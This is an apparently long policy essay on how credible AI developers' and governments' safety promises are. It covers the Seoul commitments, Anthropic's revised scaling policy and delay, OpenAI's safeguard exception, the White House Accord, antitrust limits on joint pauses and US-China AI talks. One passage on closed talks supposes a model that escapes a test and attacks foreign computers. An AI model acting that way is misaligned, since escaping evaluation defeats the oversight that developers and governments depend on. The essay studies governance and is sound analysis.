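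| Dangerous abilities of an unreleased model | How far ahead the developer is | Whether the model has crossed a stated danger threshold | Exact scores and release plans |
| The speed of research | Whether they are falling behind | A broad estimate from an independent evaluator | Its causes and the underlying data |
| Training methods and model design | How to catch up | Whether people can still monitor the model's reasoning | The design itself |

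Developers could also publish how much of their computing power they spend on safety. Gan points out that monitoring this share, unlike publishing research, makes no capability finding public. It also wouldn't reveal how much a developer spends on making models stronger, since the rest of its computing power also serves customers. Publishing the share would inform the public but wouldn't remove the reason to race, because in Gan's model, labs that have to spend more on safety race harder with what is left. When every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits their speed.

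Disclosure is hardest when a developer has a dangerous model it hasn't released. The developer can't warn people that such a model can break into well-defended computer systems without also telling its competitors that this is possible. A statement that the model has crossed a danger threshold reveals less than a table of scores, but it may still lead a rival to speed up. The race models don't give a strong enough reason to stay silent, because making capabilities public sometimes reduces the risk, and the models leave out the benefits of letting people prepare.

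Timing can make the choice easier. A developer could tell a regulator immediately, give the companies that run vulnerable systems time to strengthen their defences, and publish the threshold result once they have. The delay should have a fixed limit, because otherwise a developer could cite the fear of a race to keep bad news private indefinitely.

A developer can also disclose how a method affects safety without revealing the method itself. OpenAI could say that people can read less of a new model's reasoning than the previous model's, without explaining how the design works or how much more capable it makes the model. Competitors might still guess that the design had some benefit that led OpenAI to accept the drawback. But they would have to find the design themselves, while regulators and customers would know that one of the main ways to supervise the model had become weaker.

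## When a public promise binds a developer

A developer usually promises to hold back a dangerous model before it has one, when making the promise means giving up almost nothing. By the time the danger appears, the developer may have a finished model, customers waiting for it and a rival a few weeks behind, so it has much more to lose by keeping the promise. Outsiders who want to rely on the promise need to know what the developer would lose by breaking it at that point.

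### Tying hands and sinking costs

The political scientist James Fearon studied the same problem in threats between states. His *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will bring a penalty only if they back down, such as making a threat in public. The penalty for publicly going back on one's word is called an audience cost. Leaders sink costs when they spend money up front that they can't recover whatever they do next, for example by mobilising troops.

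Suppose a developer promises to delay a model by a month if tests show that it is dangerous. While the market is calm, the delay would cost 20. Breaking the promise would cost 30, because some staff would resign and some customers would leave, so the developer intends to keep it. Then a rival announces a better model, which raises the cost of the delay to 60. Breaking the promise would still cost 30, so the developer breaks it.

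Now suppose the developer had also spent 30 on safety staff and testing tools. That money is gone whether or not it delays, so the expense alone gives it no reason to accept a delay that costs 60. Outsiders can treat the spending as some evidence that the developer cares about safety, because one that cared only about speed would probably have kept the money. The spending can also affect the later decision. If the new tools cut the delay to ten days and its cost to 20, a penalty of 30 is enough again.

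Publicity can raise the cost of breaking a promise, but only under three conditions:

- **The promise is specific.** Outsiders can tell what the developer must do and when.
- **Outsiders can see a breach.** They don't depend on the developer to admit it.
- **Someone who can impose a cost cares.** This might be a regulator, an important customer or staff whom the company can't easily replace.

Even then, the penalty for breaking the promise has to outweigh what the developer would give up by keeping it at the time. The main public promises since 2023 vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

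| Promise | Condition | Who can check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: define its fourth safety level | By the time it has a model at the third level | Anyone who reads the old and new policies | Only partly done when it released such a model in May 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause training | If its safeguards fall behind its models | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026 |
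| Seoul signatories, 2024: publish a safety framework | By February 2025 | Anyone | 12 of 20 had done so by December 2025 |
| Seoul signatories, 2024: not develop or deploy a model | If they can't keep its risks below their own thresholds | Mainly each developer | Hardly any framework defines when development would stop |
| OpenAI, 2025: maintain its safeguards | Unless a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Mainly OpenAI, which must announce any change | OpenAI decides whether the exception applies |
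| Amodei and Altman, September 2026: give evaluators employee-like access | None | The evaluators | Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI |
| White House Accord, September 2026: internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None | The auditors | No legal penalty for a breach |
| Anthropic, November 2026: delay its next model | Until January, or longer if it isn't satisfied | Mainly Anthropic | Under way |
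| Anthropic, November 2026: wait 14 days before using a new model to build successors | After training any model that advances the frontier | Mainly Anthropic | An experiment |

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to define thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

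Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, and most companies eventually published one. xAI released a draft on time and said it would finish the document within three months, but took about six. No government could penalise it for being late, and the eight signatories that had published nothing by December 2025 faced no formal penalty either.

Outsiders have much more trouble checking the promise to stop, because each company sets its own thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, and without such a threshold nobody can show that a company should already have stopped.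 The study assessed documents, not conduct, so a company with a low score might still behave carefully.

Companies can also weaken these frameworks later, and Zhu's comparison of successive versions found that they usually did when they made a material change.

### Promises that developers changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. The company promised to define the fourth level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without fully defining ASL-4. The policy at the time set broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had promised.

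A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up comparison but hadn't highlighted it on its main page of past versions. The original promise was specific enough for a careful reader to see the breach, but few people outside the field had reason to care about a missing definition.

The same 2023 policy contained a more important promise, to pause training if Anthropic's safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped it in a version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could therefore still choose to pause when doing so would barely affect its competitive position, but it would no longer be obliged to pause when it risked losing ground, which is when a binding promise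 matters most.

People noticed the removal immediately, and critics objected, but the penalty seems to have been small. Nine months later, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Any objections investors had to the change didn't stop them from buying shares.

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change. If one developer pauses while less careful rivals continue, the world may be no safer. The company also gave outsiders better information by openly removing the promise than it would have by leaving it in place with no intention of honouring it. Still, a promise does not really bind a company that can cancel it just before it becomes hard to keep.

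The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes an exception that lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

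Because OpenAI must announce an adjustment, this exception is easier to monitor than a quiet revision. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the other conditions hold, and critics could hardly accuse it of breaking its word when it has already warned that it might adjust its safeguards. The exception also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If OpenAI loosens a safeguard because of one rival, another developer with a similar rule could cite OpenAI to justify loosening its own.

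### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He proposed embedded evaluators, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and coordination with China. Of these, Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators.

Altman agreed about the pace. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as saying that "pacing" means accepting slower progress than might otherwise be possible, but does not mean "stopping". He said OpenAI now prepares a safety case, a documented argument that an activity is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

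The pledge about evaluators came closest to binding the companies. METR and other organisations could ask for what it promised, and they complained when the companies offered less. Both companies then delivered part of it. The pledge to slow down included no figure, so nobody could say whether either company had broken it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his essay. That might have broken the pledge, or Anthropic might have slowed down and would otherwise have released it even sooner.

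On September 29, President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

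An external auditor could help reveal a breach, but the accord sets no penalty for one. The administration can hurt a developer in other ways, as it did in June when export controls forced Anthropic to take its best models offline. A company might therefore hesitate to embarrass the president by openly ignoring the accord. But that depends on whether he cares about the breach, and in September he dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", according to ABC News.

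Days after the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in outside evaluators. Amodei (2026) describes these arrangements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as similar to what the accord recommends. Both companies had promised them before signing, so they are poor evidence that the accord changed anything.

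### Anthropic's delay in November

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei called the delay "very substantial in a race" in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend it if the company had not made enough progress on safety and security by January.

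Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any newly trained model that advances the frontier to help make later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains that the wait is meant to stop the automation of AI research from speeding up without human supervision.

By its own account, Anthropic had already made several sacrifices. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that it had postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own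 use of another model during testing. It had also lost the training time between the original start date in November and the announcement.

Other sacrifices were still only promised. Anthropic was still moving more than 100 additional employees, and most of the delay and any extension lay ahead. How much the 14-day wait sets Anthropic back will depend on how long the company continues it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could end them without breaking its word.

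The money already spent is a better sign of Anthropic's intentions than the announcement. Some of that spending may also make it easier for Anthropic to be cautious later, as the testing tools do in the earlier example. If the new clusters protect a model's weights well, for instance, Anthropic may not have to delay the next model for the same reason. But secure computers and fixed software flaws also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, so a company that cared only about profit might have paid for much of this work too.

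Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone who would check that the company observes the wait, or a published log of how it uses new models.

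The best outside evidence for the delay is Anthropic's share prospectus. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic filed it on October 26 and stated in it that the company had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so this statement met the third condition much better than the essay did. The filing also disclosed the delay about five weeks before Amodei announced it.

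Investors did not appear to punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% the day the essay came out, WPXI reported. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the decision.

The six-week postponement may slow AI progress by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about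 four weeks later.

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, from a group that wants AI companies to slow down much more. The estimates don't contradict Amodei's claim that six weeks matters in a race, because a company can lose ground to its rivals without much affecting when dangerous AI arrives. But they suggest that the less noticed promise is more valuable for safety, provided Anthropic keeps it for years.

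### Proposed laws and the incumbents' advantage

Amodei wants Congress to turn these voluntary steps into law. He proposes risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Under his proposal, the government could also block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. In Lifland's model, the longer wait, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

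The law would partly solve the credibility problem, because a developer could no longer cancel its promise when keeping it became burdensome. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, a point Zvi Mowshowitz endorses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But Mowshowitz doubts that required reports and tests would achieve much by themselves, since a determined company could write a report that met the rules but revealed little.

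Other critics think such laws would mainly protect the companies that ask for them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who argues that rules for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents write the regulations and shut out everyone else. He also objects that Amodei, who says a lot about controlling AI, says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, a permanent evaluator and a three-month wait much more easily than a newcomer can.

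Amodei's proposal would apply only to companies at the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, probably including Argil. The objection is stronger for a newcomer about to reach the frontier, which would face the full cost with much less revenue. Legislators could reduce established companies' advantage by paying for the tests or charging fees in proportion to revenue. They could also let companies appeal decisions to block their models. Anthropic may benefit commercially from a rule that also makes AI safer, so its motives don't settle whether Congress should pass the rule. But they are a good reason to have others write it, especially after Anthropic's much weaker draft bill leaked in October.

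### Why developers want joint limits

In the earlier example, the developer broke its promise because a rival's new model raised the developer's loss for a month's delay from 20 to 60. If the rival had to wait as well, the loss would fall back towards 20, and the same penalty of 30 would be enough to make the developer keep its promise. This is the main reason for a careful developer to want a limit that applies to everyone.

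OpenAI has argued for joint limits several times in 2026. In June, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In September, according to ABC News, OpenAI representatives told reporters they had talked to Anthropic, Google and other companies about pausing development.

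On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI also wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, the company argues that more careful developers would be at a competitive disadvantage without shared standards. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The essay gives no numerical limit, date or enforcement body, so it would be almost impossible to accuse OpenAI of breaking it.

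Pachocki had made a more specific proposal on November 22. He suggested that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, to set common limits. A lower value means better predictions. OpenAI usually works with its logarithm, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives these values from tests on OpenAI's own computer code:

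| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, assuming natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A recent model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely options. Small changes in perplexity can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do.

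Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models better, for example by finding a successor to today's methods of reading a model's chain of thought. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, after which capabilities might improve faster than monitoring. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not his proposed limit.

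The measure has serious weaknesses, most of which Pachocki acknowledges. Companies use different test data, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI may not mean the same thing at Google. Letting a model reason for longer can make it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model. He therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

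OpenAI published its own figures first, although Pachocki admitted that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. In Fearon's terms, this was a small sunk cost. Publishing first made OpenAI's proposal slightly more believable than if it had only asked others to disclose, but no other developer was reported to have agreed.

Amodei believes a developer can also influence its rivals without an agreement. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he admits that the approach works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the race by staying ahead. This pressure may spread a safeguard that is easy to adopt, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress.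 Google, for example, released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker.

### What competition law allows

US antitrust law makes joint limits difficult because it forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to fix prices or reduce output as illegal without asking whether it had benefits. An agreement between AI companies to stop training better models could look like an agreement to reduce output.

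A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because antitrust law assumes that competition is good for the public, and only Congress can decide otherwise. AI developers could distinguish their case by showing that they were agreeing on a technical safety standard, not on prices, but they might still lose.

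Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of antitrust action may discourage useful cooperation that would be lawful. In 2024 the government withdrew its official guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Anthropic asked regulators that year to explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would permit.

Forms of cooperation differ in how much they restrict competition:

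- **Deciding alone.** A developer can delay its own model or publish its own limits, as long as it hasn't agreed with rivals to do so.
- **Sharing safety information.** Developers can usually exchange test methods and accounts of accidents. The risk increases if they also share prices, release dates or product plans.
- **Setting technical standards.** Developers can often agree on how to test models, especially if anyone can take part and nobody uses the standard to exclude competitors.
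- **Agreeing to pause or to limit capabilities.** This carries the greatest risk, because the agreement directly restricts what the companies develop.
- **Asking for a law.** Competitors can generally lobby the government together, even for a rule that would benefit them.

Altman said in September that companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before giving the public more confidence. They can adopt safety cases and outside auditors without either, but it is less clear that they can adopt Pachocki's common limits. Altman had said in July that it was hard to find a way to slow down without appearing to collude or closing the market to competitors, according to the Russian business magazine Inc. Publishing the proposal makes it less suspicious than a private deal because regulators and smaller companies can object, but companies that accepted it would still be making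 an agreement.

Felstead suggests that Congress could adapt existing laws that protect joint research and information sharing, or that regulators could issue new guidance. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement, but customers and states can still sue. A narrow exemption could cover safety limits and exclude prices, wages and the division of customers.

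Congress could also set the limit itself, and companies obeying the same law would not be making an agreement with one another. But American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, which Amodei thinks are usually no more than six to twelve months behind. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

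## Public and secret talks between governments

Like a developer's promise, a government's promise to another government to limit AI has to remain worth keeping. It also has to satisfy people at home who took no part in the talks, so negotiators have to decide how much of their bargaining to do in public.

### Two-level games

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each must also persuade an audience at home to accept the result. That audience might be voters, a legislature, large companies or a ruling party. A win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the set of deals that a home audience would accept. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

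Suppose countries A and B are negotiating how many days developers must wait before they use a newly trained model to build its successor. A's audience would accept up to 60 days, and B's audience insists on at least 30, so they could agree on any wait from 30 to 60 days. Each leader would gain 10 from such a deal compared with no deal.

If the talks take place in public, A's leader might vow never to accept more than 40 days. The leader would lose 15 in support by breaking that vow, so a 50-day deal would leave them 5 worse off than no deal. The range of possible deals shrinks to 30 to 40 days. This helps A if it wants a short wait, because B must now accept at most 40 days or get no deal. But if B's leader has publicly vowed to accept no fewer than 45 days, every possible deal breaks at least one vow, and the talks fail even though both audiences would have accepted 50 days.

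Publicity can also make a deal possible. Suppose A's leader would gain 12 by secretly ignoring the waiting period, and B fears this. If B discovers that A has broken a private promise, B retaliates and A's leader loses 10. If the promise was public, voters and allies object too, and the leader loses 30. With a 50% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 5 for breaking a private promise and 15 for breaking a public one. A's leader would keep only the public promise, so B has a reason to insist on one. If the chance of discovery were below 40%, A's leader would gain by breaking even the public promise.

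Putnam also distinguished leaders who choose to break an agreement from leaders who can't carry it out because their legislature or public rejects it. Secret talks make rejection more likely if negotiators misjudge what people at home will accept. An international deal can also make a policy easier to adopt at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Putnam argued that some officials in each government already wanted these policies, but probably could not have gotten them adopted without the deal.

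### Do audiences punish broken promises?

The second example depends on audience costs. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz tested whether voters impose them. He gave more than 1,100 American adults a description of an imaginary crisis in which one country invades another. Some read that the president had promised to stay out and did so. Others read that the president had threatened to push back the invader and then did nothing.

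The outcome was the same in both versions, but about half of those who read about the empty threat disapproved of the president, compared with about a third of the others, a difference of about 16 percentage points. Tomz found that the penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and that politically active people reacted more strongly.

These results show that people dislike inconsistency when a researcher points it out to them. In a real crisis they also hear excuses, and they may care more about avoiding a war. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoided threats that left them no way out. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier statement.

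Leaders can also reduce the penalty for backing down by explaining why they did it. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), found in survey experiments that Americans punished a president much less for backing down if he said that new information had changed his mind. This is a serious problem for promises about AI, because a leader who wants to abandon a limit can nearly always point to a new model, a new attack or an intelligence report about a rival, and the public can seldom check whether it justified the change.

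Most of this research concerns threats to use force, whereas an AI agreement would mainly consist of promises not to do something. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Jack Levy and colleagues compared the two and found that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, but less than they disapproved of one who made a threat and backed down. If the same is true of AI, a government that promises restraint and then speeds up development may lose fairly little public support at home.

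### Promises by autocracies

China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but they may still have to answer to other powerful people. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that elites in many autocracies can remove a leader who embarrasses the country, and that foreigners can often see this. She found that threats by single-party governments were about as credible as threats by democracies. Leaders who personally control the party, army and security services are harder to punish. Xi Jinping has concentrated power since 2012, so Weeks's findings about single-party states may overstate how much he would lose by breaking a promise.

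Chinese public opinion matters too, although the government can influence it. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran survey experiments in China about territorial disputes for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague, tough statements even if no action followed. They also supported restraint more when the government presented it as a step towards future success.

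A Chinese promise to the United States is therefore more believable if the government makes it explicitly and tells its own people about it. If the government keeps the promise secret, few Chinese citizens or officials can blame Xi for breaking it.

### The case for closed talks

David Stasavage's *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004) explains why negotiators behave differently when their constituents are watching. Constituents are often unsure whether their representative is on their side, so a representative can reassure them by taking an uncompromising position in public, even when a compromise would serve constituents better. In secret talks, constituents can't see what position their representative takes, so negotiators can trade concessions.

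During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy promised to remove American missiles from Turkey if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, but he insisted that Moscow keep the promise secret. A public trade would have angered allies and many American voters. The secret trade helped end the crisis, and the American missiles left Turkey the following April. But for more than 20 years, most people believed that Kennedy had prevailed mainly through toughness, which was a misleading lesson for later leaders.

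Closed talks also let governments discuss information they can't publish. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study governments that know of a violation but stay silent because revealing the evidence would expose a spy or a surveillance method. They argue that these governments share more when an international body can receive and protect the information. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, got better at receiving and protecting intelligence in the 1990s, and member states gave it more.

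AI incidents could pose a similar difficulty. If American officials discovered that a Chinese model had escaped a test and was attacking foreign computers, a public warning might reveal how they knew. A confidential warning would reveal less, but it would still go directly to China. Carnegie and Carson's solution relies on a third party that both sides trust with secrets, and the United States and China have not created one for AI.

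Unofficial talks also let people explore ideas in private. Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) describes an AI dialogue that the centre, part of Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. In a separate series on the digital economy, former officials, academics and business people from China and the United States talked off the record for four days in October 2025. They then published the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). This let participants speak freely while still showing the public what they had agreed, although the agreement bound neither government.

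### The case against closed talks

If a promise is secret, the public can't punish a government for breaking it. Each government can also describe the talks in whatever way suits it, and nobody outside the talks can tell which account is right. If the details come out later, voters or legislators may reject a deal they had no chance to influence.

Secrecy can also hide a bad bargain. Stasavage himself warned that representatives who negotiate in private may pursue their own interests instead of their constituents'. In 2026 Trump and Xi discussed AI at the same meetings as tariffs, farm exports, computer chips and Taiwan. A leader could weaken an AI safety demand in exchange for larger soybean sales, and the people affected by the AI risk might never find out.

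Governments can limit these problems by bargaining in private and publishing what they agree on. Kennedy's trade shows this isn't always possible, since publishing the deal could have destroyed it. But a promise about how governments will handle dangerous AI accidents is less embarrassing than a concession on missiles, and it works better if many officials and companies know about it.

### The two texts of September

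American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI on May 14, 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, each government issued its own account afterwards, and the talks produced no major agreement or concrete cooperation. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

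The public learned of plans for September talks from a Reuters story on July 21, which relied on five anonymous sources, according to Quartz (2026). The two governments had not yet settled the dates, participants or agenda. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators told their audience that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. This account makes an agreement easier to defend in China, but could make it look like weakness in the United States.

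Before Xi arrived in Washington, Trump lowered expectations by writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. Neither leader had publicly promised the agreement that followed.

The White House published its account late on September 25, and China published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two accounts match closely except in their terms for the technology and a few smaller details.

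| Subject | White House, September 25 | Chinese government, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The sides agree on establishing them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
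| Emergency contact | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", a term that usually means AI far more capable than people. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Mint reported in *US-China AI hotline?* that China neither confirmed nor denied this. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice of words, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

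The different names let each government present the deal in its own way at home, which probably made agreement easier. Trump could claim that Xi had accepted his term, and Xi didn't have to use it. But the names could confuse an official who had to decide whether an accident involving an ordinary chatbot or a hacking agent counted as an "SI incident".

Neither text settles that question. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that at talks before the summit the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. If the governments adopted that standard, they would still have to decide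 whether a break-in such as the one at Hugging Face met it.

Some people compared the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The written agreement for the hotline specified its equipment and cable routes, so each side knew when the other had done its part. But a working line is no use if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023 when, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September texts do not oblige either government to report an incident or reply to a warning.

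The two governments also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called it an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Both men were reassuring their own side about the same short text. Their positions would allow a bilateral warning system, but not an international body with power over American developers.

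### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on November 10 in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. The countries had also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent added that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

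Exchanging testing methods would go further than the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views. But Bessent was describing what he expected, and neither government had published a plan to do so. His warning about differences may have been partly meant for Americans who feared that Trump would concede too much to China.

In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, an article for China's state news agency, Shi and Liu (2026) gave Chinese readers a warmer account of the dialogue, reporting that it was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. They used the term "artificial intelligence" and left out Bessent's warning about illusions and his hopes for exchanging testing methods. Anyone in China who relied on the article would have known less about what the United States expected from the talks, although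 any article for general readers has to omit something.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent through data centres abroad. The meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Iran and other subjects, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It isn't clear whether the governments counted the meeting as the AI exchange they had promised for November.

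According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said China and the US should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control. He had said much the same in Washington two months earlier. The newspaper, which the Chinese Communist Party controls, did not mention military AI in its account of his remarks.

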